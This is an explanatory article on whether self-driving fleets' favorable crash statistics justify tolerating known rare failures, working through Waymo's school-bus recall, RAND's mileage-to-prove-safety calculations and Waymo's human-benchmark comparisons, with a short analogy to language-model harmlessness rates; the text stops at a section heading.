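# Fleet crash statistics and the acceptance of known rare failures, in self-driving cars and language models

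## What does it mean to justify a known failure by a fleet's crash record?

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reports that its driverless cars have had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining why those cars still pass stopped school buses. Most of these incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

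A fleet's crash record is an average that the company calculates by dividing the crashes of all its vehicles by the miles they drove, then compares with the figure for human drivers. A known edge-case failure is a mistake that the company knows its system can make in an identifiable, uncommon situation. A fleet can have an excellent average and still have such a failure, and the dispute is over whether the average gives the company a good reason to keep the cars in service.

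### The argument

Spelled out, the case for tolerating the failure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The fleet crashes less often than human drivers do.
2. The fleet's crash rate already counts the harm from the known failure.
3. Stopping or restricting the fleet would return people to more dangerous driving.
4. So the operator may accept the failure.

The four lines above are a reconstruction, since companies seldom make the whole argument in one place and none has adopted it as policy. Tesla came close in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), a reply to a Washington Post article about crashes involving its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. The company wrote that, given its crash data, it would be "morally indefensible" not to offer such systems to more customers, and it dismissed the newspaper's cases as anecdotes that could not stand in for billions of miles of driving.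 Waymo has been more careful, and did not defend the school-bus failure by pointing to its average. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better."

Premise 1 depends on how many miles it takes to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, and on what Waymo's and Tesla's published comparisons establish.

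Premise 2 is less simple than it looks, because a failure enters a crash rate only when it causes a crash. Waymo's filing with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists no collisions from the school-bus behavior. The average therefore included the harm up to that date, which was zero, but not the risk to a child on the next crossing. The question for this premise is how a fleet with a good record can have a serious known failure.

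Premise 3 is a claim about what people would do otherwise. Waymo supports a version of it with a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. The study modeled the release of automated cars at different dates and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But that result concerns when to introduce a whole technology. An operator with one known fault has other choices, such as repairing the software or keeping the cars away from the situation that provokes the fault. Also, not every passenger would go back to traveling by car if robotaxis were withdrawn. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a lawyer, point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that robotaxis may draw passengers from mass transit, which is far safer than human driving.

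The conclusion also depends on an unstated judgment that total harm determines whether the failure is acceptable. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths overall but doubles pedestrian deaths. Someone who counts only the total would have to welcome this system, and many people would not. The same problem arises in law, where regulators and courts must decide whether a good average justifies a defect.

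### What a crash rate measures

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity divided by the miles driven, usually given as crashes per million miles. Dividing by miles accounts for fleet growth. A company that doubles its driving can have more crashes even if its cars improve, and a raw count would show only the increase.

The numerator can also mislead, because counting crashes gives a different rate from counting crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Police statistics for the United States in 2022 come to 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the national crash rate makes the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad as it is.

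Miles are a sensible denominator for the total harm a fleet does, but a poor one for judging whether a car can handle a particular situation. Suppose a fleet meets some situation once in 10,000 miles and mishandles it one time in ten. That is one failure in 100,000 miles, which sounds rare. But the conditional failure rate, which is how often the system fails when it is in that situation, is 10%, which is very high. Waymo's engineers use both denominators. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which sets out their guidelines for approving a software release, measures compliance with traffic rules by events per mile or by successes per encounter.

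The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers with which the fleet's rate is compared, and choosing it partly determines how safe the fleet must be. Waymo uses everybody who drives in the counties it serves, including drunk and distracted drivers, and weights the rate toward the districts where its own cars drive most. This comparison tests whether Waymo improves on present conditions. The United Nations and European Union rules for approving automated vehicles set a stricter standard, which a fleet could fail even if it were safer than the average driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that those rules treat risk as unreasonable when its overall level is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle."

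Serious crashes are rare, so luck has a large effect on the count, and a 95% confidence interval shows how large. If a fleet has three serious crashes in 100 million miles, its rate is 0.03 per million, and the standard calculation for such counts, which Waymo also uses, gives an interval from about 0.006 to 0.088. Thirty crashes in a billion miles give the same rate but a narrower interval, roughly 0.020 to 0.043. The 95% means that if the same driving were repeated many times, with a new interval calculated each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the fleet's true rate. Statisticians call the difference between fleet and benchmark significant when the interval for that difference excludes zero. Waymo describes this as being 95% confident that the result is not due to chance, which is a common but loose interpretation.

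The interval accounts only for chance variation in the crash count. It doesn't include error from a benchmark that describes the wrong drivers or from crashes that people fail to report. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects one of its benchmarks for this, but acknowledges that the uncertainty of the correction is hard to calculate. It publishes no comparison for deaths alone because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

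### Supervised and driverless systems

It also matters whose driving the record describes. Tesla's Autopilot is supervised driving, in which the software steers and brakes while a human must watch and take over. This is Level 2 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering body, and Tesla stresses that the driver remains responsible throughout. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, where the system handles all of the driving within a restricted area or set of conditions and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. This description of Level 4 comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes. A system's operating domain is its set of restrictions on roads, weather, speeds and times. Waymo calls the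 distance its cars cover with no human driver aboard rider-only miles, though remote staff can still answer queries from a car.

A supervised fleet's crash rate reflects both the software and the human driver. If the software makes the same dangerous mistake every day and an attentive driver always corrects it, the rate stays low. So a good supervised record is weak evidence about what the software would do alone, and it can hide a known failure more thoroughly than a driverless record.

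### Recalls and known failures

NHTSA says the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets it issue safety standards and require manufacturers to recall vehicles that breach a standard or have a safety defect. Manufacturers begin many recalls themselves, while others follow an investigation or a court order. Manufacturers must notify NHTSA of defects that involve an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, and the agency's Office of Defects Investigation also looks for them. In a 2016 bulletin, NHTSA said that a vulnerability in automated driving technology counts as such a defect if it poses an unreasonable risk.

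A software recall is often a remote update. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) explains that an update is legally a recall if it repairs a safety problem, but not if it merely adds a feature. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, and the company had already updated all of them by the time it filed the papers. A software recall therefore need not take any cars off the road. NHTSA can later open a recall query to find out whether the remedy worked, as it did here in November 2026.

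A failure has to be known before it can prompt a recall. Engineers who follow ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise from the limits of a design, use the term "triggering condition" for the specific circumstance that exposes a weakness. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back of a long articulated bus because its software tracked the front half and disregarded the back half, a failure that was unknown until that day. They warn that there may be a very large number of such hazards, each so rare that testing before release will miss many of them.

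A fleet's average crash rate is useful evidence about unknown failures, perhaps the best there is, because it includes whatever the cars happened to meet. Once a failure is known, the operator can get better evidence by counting the encounters, replaying them in simulation and directly estimating how often the cars fail in that situation. High mileage makes the average more precise, but it also gives a rare failure more chances to happen. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency had one filmed incident when it opened its first school-bus investigation. Based on its talks with Waymo and the roughly two million miles the fleet was covering each week, NHTSA judged that earlier similar incidents were highly likely.

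### Three claims that run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using one body of evidence for three different claims.

"Safer on average" means the fleet causes less harm per mile than the human driving it replaces. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. The claim is about miles already driven, and crash rates are the right evidence for it.

"Safe enough to deploy" is a judgment about a particular version of the system, made before it goes on the road. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) asks whether the remaining risk is "acceptably low", and Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide. Only one of them compares a predicted crash rate with a human benchmark; others concern traffic rules, behavior near pedestrians and cyclists, and scenarios with a high potential for injury. Waymo also says its crash statistics do not establish what level of safety is reasonable. Favarò and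 colleagues call the choice between aggregate measures and measures of single events a "false choice" and require both. They publish no numerical thresholds, so an outsider can see what kind of test a release must pass but not how hard it is to pass.

The claim "this defect may stay" is narrower still, because it concerns one identified fault after release. The usual standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, under which no remaining hazard, taken on its own, may pose a risk that society would judge unacceptable. According to Koopman and Widen, automotive engineers ordinarily analyze and reduce each hazard separately and are not required to add up the risk of the whole vehicle. NHTSA similarly looks for a specific behavior or design flaw behind a pattern of harm, and has not historically weighed the vehicle's net effect on safety.

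A fleet can meet the standard for one of these claims and fail another. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs at empty intersections and has fewer rear-end collisions. It might be safer on average, but it would break the law by design, and they expect that people would still see its risk as unreasonable. Waymo's conduct in 2025 fits this distinction. According to the recall report, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

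The claims are easier to confuse because the vocabulary varies. Under the UN and EU definition that Nolte and colleagues quote, "unreasonable" refers to the overall level of risk, so comparing totals addresses part of what is addressed in American practice by examining single hazards.

### The same argument for language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, report a similar figure called the harmlessness rate, which is the share of a model's answers, on a test set or in real use, that graders judge harmless. When someone finds a kind of request that regularly produces a dangerous answer, the developer can point out that such answers are a tiny part of the total and that withdrawing the model would deprive everyone else of a useful tool. This is the same argument as the one about cars, but the data behind it differ. A test's designers decide how many questions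 of each kind it contains, whereas a taxi fleet's miles depend on where its passengers want to go. Some users also deliberately look for requests that make a model fail, while Waymo's cars meet school buses only by chance.

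## How many miles show that a fleet is safer than human drivers?

The number of miles needed depends mostly on the kind of harm. Injuries are common enough that a fleet of a few thousand robotaxis can be compared with human drivers within months. Deaths are about 70 times rarer, and Waymo, which has by far the largest driverless service in the United States, has still not driven enough miles to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

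*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the standard calculation. It is a RAND report, separate from the study of release dates that Waymo cites. At the time, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars. They had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009 and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with a death. Americans were driving nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes, and the rates per 100 million miles were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes.

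Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles an automated fleet must drive to: (1) show, by having no failures, that its failure rate is no higher than that of human drivers; (2) estimate its failure rate to a chosen precision; and (3) show that its failure rate is lower than that of human drivers, even though it sometimes fails. A "failure" is whatever event the analyst is counting, such as a death or an injury.

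### A record without failures

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F, and the chance of completing a mile without one R, so that R = 1 − F. If every mile carries the same chance, and no mile affects another, the chance of n deathless miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If that chance is very small for a fleet that is only as safe as human drivers, a clean record is good evidence that the fleet is at least that safe. The confidence level, C, is one minus that chance:

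C = 1 − Rⁿ

Rearranging gives the distance, where ln is the natural logarithm:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For the human death rate, R is 0.9999999891. At 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109, and dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(R) is close to −F when F is small, the distance needed for 95% confidence is about 3 / F. Conversely, n miles without a failure rule out failure rates above 3 / n. Ten million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, which is about 27 times the human rate. Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even ten million miles would not support statistical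 conclusions about safety.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. At 99%, the fleet would need about 420 million miles, and at 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million.

### Measuring the failure rate

No real fleet will be perfect, so 275 million miles is a minimum. The random variation in a count of rare events is roughly its square root, so an estimate of the actual rate becomes more precise as failures accumulate. Kalra and Paddock use δ for the desired precision, as a fraction of the rate, and z for a number set by the confidence level, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The required number of failures, x, is

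x = (z / δ)²

Dividing by the failure rate that the analyst expects, λ*, converts failures into miles:

n = (z / δ)² / λ*

Estimating the death rate to within 20% means setting δ to 0.2, which gives an x of 96 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 people had died.

A safer fleet must drive farther before its death rate can be measured precisely, because the precision depends on the number of deaths. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths, whatever the rate is. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have to drive 88 billion miles to reach that number, ten times as far as a fleet that matched the human rate.

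### Showing a difference

A regulator may need only good evidence that the fleet's rate is below the human one, not its exact value. Kalra and Paddock's test for this allows for two kinds of error. One is concluding that the fleet is safer when it is not, and the accepted chance of this error, α, is 5% here. The other is failing to detect that a fleet is safer, and the accepted chance of this error is β. Statistical power, 1 − β, is the chance that the test detects a real difference of a given size.

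If H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, which the analyst has to guess beforehand, the distance is

n = λ × [(z₁₋α + z₁₋β) / (H − λ)]²

The two z values, from the normal distribution (the bell curve), are 1.645 for an α of 5% and 0.842 for a power of 80%. If H is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, λ is 0.872 and the formula gives 11.3 billion miles.

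Kalra and Paddock also give a lower figure of about 5 billion miles (4,965,183,486 before rounding), which some articles misreport as 500 billion. The lower figure leaves out the allowance for β, so the test has a power of only 50%. A fleet that really was 20% safer would have an even chance of failing it after 5 billion miles through bad luck alone.

The distances are far smaller for injuries and crashes:

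| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

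The size of the improvement matters even more than the type of harm, because the number of miles needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the fleet's rate and the human rate. A fleet only 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles to show that its death rate is lower. A very safe fleet is therefore relatively easy to tell apart from human drivers, even though its own rate is hard to measure precisely.

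However, the formula becomes unreliable for large improvements. It assumes that counts follow a bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the analyst expects more than 30 failures. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, it gives about 180 million miles, which is too low because even a perfect fleet would need 275 million. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, gives about 580 million. Over that distance, the human rate would produce about six deaths. A fleet 80% safer would have an 87% chance of two or fewer, which would be a statistically significant improvement.

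Injuries are a much easier test than deaths for a fleet of Waymo's size. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, which is local and corrected for unreported crashes, is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the 271.3 million rider-only miles that Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026. Waymo counts 841 fewer, a gap too large to plausibly be luck. At the national death rate, there would be about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would be only borderline evidence that Waymo is safer.

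Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing Waymo with human drivers comes from Waymo's own crashes, because they are the smaller set. Waymo showed this in reply to critics who sometimes object that its miles are a tiny sample beside the trillions that Americans drive. It took 34 of its airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles and varied the assumed mileage of the human drivers. The difference in crash rates stayed significant even when the human drivers had only 10 million miles, and the confidence interval hardly changed above 100 million.

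### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars

Waymo's total through June 2026 is 3.7 million miles short of the 275-million-mile threshold. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week and at that rate would have passed the threshold in early July. But the threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars.

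At least two of the deaths occurred within the 271.3 million miles. *Waymo Crash Data*, a law firm's page that is now out of date, lists a crash in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, as the only fatal one. The second death followed a crash in September 2025, when a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot. The collision threw him into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). An earlier article there, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, quoted the columnist Brad Templeton, a former adviser to Waymo, who thought the company was apparently not at fault.

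A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026. Police said a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The death came after the June cutoff, and Dallas is not one of the five areas in Waymo's total.

The true number could be higher, because Waymo reports fatal crashes only as part of the category "serious injury or worse". It says its mileage is still too low for a separate result on deaths. Its percentages imply about three crashes in the whole category through June 2026, so there can be few further fatal crashes, apart from any for which Waymo could not obtain a police report.

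With two deaths, a fleet needs about 580 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that of human drivers, up from 275 million with no deaths. Waymo would need some 300 million more miles without another death, which is about a year and a half at its pace in the spring of 2026. Its rate so far is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, below the human rate of 1.09, but the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from far below the human rate to about twice as high, at 2.3.

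The comparison is also rough. It counts all deaths in crashes involving a Waymo car, whoever caused the crash. When a Waymo collides with another vehicle, it also counts any death against Waymo's miles alone, whereas the national rate counts each death once against the miles of all vehicles. Both make Waymo look worse. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is not the right benchmark for a service that drives mainly on city streets.

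Waymo has some indirect evidence on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the crashes that people have, but they cannot reveal a fatal crash that only an automated car would cause.

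### When the assumptions fail

These calculations all assume that every mile has the same chance of a failure and that the miles are independent. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) make the same assumptions in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* so that they can compare their results with RAND's, but they warn that the assumptions may not hold, especially when a developer keeps changing the software.

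Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases, explaining that dividing them would reduce statistical power. Because the fleet is growing, nearly a fifth of the total came from the second quarter of 2026. If one release had driven that whole quarter, about 50 million miles, without a death, the rule of three would rule out only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles for that release, more than five times the human rate. Waymo's benchmark predicts about 190 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo could therefore quickly detect an update that made the cars much more likely to injure people, but an update that added a rare fatal error could go unnoticed for a long time.

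There is a reasonable case for counting miles driven on earlier software. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car might have a separate safety system, simple enough to verify by conventional methods, that keeps its overall reliability roughly constant while the machine-learning parts change. But they also show that a past trend is weak evidence about the next release. They fitted models of software improvement to 528 disengagements, cases where control passed to the human test driver, that Waymo reported over 51 months of testing. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They caution that even a model whose past predictions were accurate cannot give high confidence about the software after its latest change, because that change might have made the failure rate much worse and the model's predictions would not reflect this until the next failure.

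If engineers redesign part of the system after a fatal crash, the miles driven before the redesign become weaker evidence about the new version. The same is true when an operator repairs a known failure. The operator can't use the earlier record to prove that the repair made the cars safer, though it may well have.

The evidence is also weaker in a new city. Of Waymo's miles through June 2026, 92.1 million were in Phoenix and 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, but only 8.6 million were in Atlanta. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction from its human benchmark. But that benchmark predicts only about 1.9 such crashes, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none. The Phoenix record is relevant to Atlanta to the extent that crashes have the same causes in both cities. It is less relevant to freeways, where Waymo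 says it has few miles, or to snow, which is rare in the cities it has analyzed.

The miles are not fully independent either, because a fleet's cars share software and remote services. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. A calculation that treats those crashes as independent events understates the uncertainty. A fleet may also drive millions of miles without encountering a fault that stops all its cars at once.

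The rate for human drivers is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treat it as known, but they point out that one year's figure is only an estimate and that the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Accounting for this uncertainty would require even more miles.

### Adding evidence from before road testing

Engineers faced this problem in aviation before robotaxis existed. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined claims that an aircraft system would cause fewer than one accident in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion accident-free hours, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to an engineers' mailing list, Strigini recalled their conclusion that the limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to people's existing confidence.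 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also argued in 1993 that testing could not establish reliability at this level. They added that running several separately written versions of a program would not solve the problem, because engineers cannot assume that the versions fail independently.

In the same exchange, Derek Jones, a software engineer, called it silly for RAND to estimate that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years, since the estimate assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to prove a car safe before its mass release, and a fleet of 100,000 cars has already been released. Aviation regulators can see afterward that most airliners had few accidents, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the exceptions. Likewise,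 regulators can learn a good deal about past driving from Waymo's 271.3 million miles, but those miles accumulated only after the company had put driverless cars among the public.

Before release, therefore, most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as simulation and the verification of safety systems. Zhao and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to combine such evidence with road miles. RAND's 95% confidence means that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record, not that the tested fleet has a 95% probability of being safe. Bayesian statistics can give the probability that a fleet is safe, but it requires a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test.

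A detailed prior can smuggle in optimistic assumptions, so their method asks for very little. The assessor names a target failure rate, ε, and a probability, θ, that the system already meets it. The method then searches all the priors that fit those statements and uses the least favorable one. If nobody has died, that prior puts the probability θ exactly at the target and all the rest just above p, the rate that the developer wants to rule out. After n deathless miles, the probability that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

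θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A developer might be 90% sure, before road testing, that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Then θ is 0.9, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundredth of p. The odds that the cars meet the target start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for a probability of 95%. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by about 1 + (p − ε), so the developer needs ln(19/9) / (p − ε) miles, or 69 million, which is a quarter of RAND's 275 million. A developer who is only 10% sure starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles.

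The shorter distance is justified only if the developer has good grounds for being 90% sure. The most promising source of such grounds is the kind of simple, separately verified safety system described above, but Zhao and colleagues say that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels now expected of automated cars is an unsolved problem. Their method also requires far more miles once deaths occur. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have roughly 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, and with that many deaths the method requires 78.9 billion miles to support the claim that the fleet is 20% safer.

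Waymo could not use the 69-million-mile result for its present record. A fleet with one-hundredth of the national death rate would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of two or more deaths in 271.3 million miles, so an assessor who counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo car would have to abandon that prior. An assessor who counts only deaths caused by the Waymo car's driving might keep it, but would have to compare the fleet with a lower human rate that also excludes deaths caused by somebody else.

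## What do Waymo's comparisons with human drivers establish?

Waymo's comparisons establish that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in the five areas it analyzes: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used a different method and reached the same conclusion for all of these areas except Atlanta, which it did not cover. The exact size of the difference is less certain because it depends on how researchers construct the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark rate for injury crashes is about five times as high as the one IIHS used.

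### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such minor contact, so comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with those reported by human drivers would make Waymo look worse than it is.

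Waymo therefore focuses on outcomes found in both sets of records: an injury of any severity, a serious injury or death, and an airbag deployment. It counts a crash regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in the Waymo car. It leaves out crashes in which its car was parked or made no contact with anything, because police databases also leave out such vehicles. A pile-up that a Waymo car caused without making contact would therefore not be counted.

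*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) estimates human crash rates from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo used, which did not include freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) has since added freeway benchmarks, but Waymo's published results still cover only surface streets.

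Waymo then makes two adjustments. The first accounts for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%. It applies this correction only to the benchmark for injuries of any severity. Leaving the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments uncorrected probably makes its cars look slightly worse.

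The second adjustment uses a method from Chen and colleagues (2024) to account for where the cars drive within each area. Waymo divides the area into small map cells, finds the human crash rate in each, and averages those rates, weighting each cell by the miles Waymo drives there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its benchmark should be 5, the rate human drivers would have if they split their driving the same way. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day in this way, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

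Finally, Waymo counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, on both sides of the comparison.

Most of these choices follow a published set of good practices. In *RAVE Checklist* (RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) made fifteen recommendations for studies that compare automated fleets with human drivers. The group included researchers from Waymo, its then rival Cruise, IIHS, the reinsurer Swiss Re and several universities. They recommend matching the two sets of data as closely as possible and, where doubt remains, underestimating the automated system's safety. They consider "is it safer than human drivers?" too broad a research question and prefer to ask whether a driverless fleet has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area. They also warn that a percentage reduction in minor crashes does not imply the same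 reduction in severe ones, because severe crashes can have different causes.

### Results through June 2026

These are Waymo's crash rates per million miles, with the human benchmark after each:

| Area | Rider-only miles | Serious injury or death | Any injury | Airbag deployment in any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.01 vs. 0.21 | 0.67 vs. 3.77 | 0.29 vs. 1.61 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.01 vs. 0.10 | 0.56 vs. 1.95 | 0.30 vs. 1.32 |
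| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.02 vs. 0.39 | 0.67 vs. 6.71 | 0.32 vs. 1.93 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.00 vs. 0.15 | 0.86 vs. 2.49 | 0.28 vs. 1.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.00 vs. 0.17 | 0.52 vs. 3.25 | 0.24 vs. 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.00 vs. 0.22 | 0.81 vs. 6.44 | 0.23 vs. 2.77 |

Overall, Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, but most of that variation comes from differences in the human crash rate. Waymo's own rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city, while the benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix.

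The type of crash makes a bigger difference. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, divided Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now publishes the same breakdown for the longer distance. For crashes with any injury, the main groups are:

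| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes are a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of the roughly 183 that Waymo had. Without them, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 89%. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so its table doesn't show whether its cars hit other vehicles or were hit by them. IIHS found that the Waymo car was nearly always the one hit.

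### The three crashes behind the 95% figure

Waymo's best-known result, 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, depends on very few events. Waymo gives the reduction as 94.82%, or 55 crashes. If human drivers would have had E such crashes and Waymo had x, then

E − x = 55 and x / E = 0.0518

which gives an E of 58 and an x of 3. Waymo's percentages for individual cities imply that one of the three happened in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

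With only three crashes, the confidence interval is wide. In the exact Poisson method, its upper limit is the average, μ, at which three or fewer crashes would have only a 2.5% chance:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025

The upper limit for the expected number of serious crashes, at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, is 8.77. The lower limit, at which three or more would have the same chance, is 0.62. Over 271.3 million miles, these limits are 0.032 and 0.002 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The reduction is therefore between 85% and 99%.

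San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected crashes, so an inflated benchmark there would exaggerate the overall reduction. But in the other four areas, Waymo had one serious crash where human drivers would have had about 25, and the lower end of the interval for that reduction is still 78%.

The count of three serious crashes may be slightly too low. Waymo requests a police report only if its federal crash report alleges a serious injury or a death, and includes the crash only if the police also recorded one. It would therefore miss a crash if it first reported an injury as moderate and the police later graded it as serious. It also marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time. These gaps could change the percentage but are unlikely to change the conclusion, because chance could plausibly explain the difference from human drivers only if Waymo had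 more than 40 serious crashes.

The small number of crashes makes the trend hard to interpret. In March, Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction, based on about 170 million miles. That also implies three crashes, so Waymo seems to have counted no new ones over the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20. The cars may have improved, but a fleet that had not improved would still have had a 17% chance of no crashes over that distance. Some police reports may also not have arrived yet.

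Two of the three crashes are presumably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe, so the 95% is not an estimate of the reduction in deaths.

### The IIHS study

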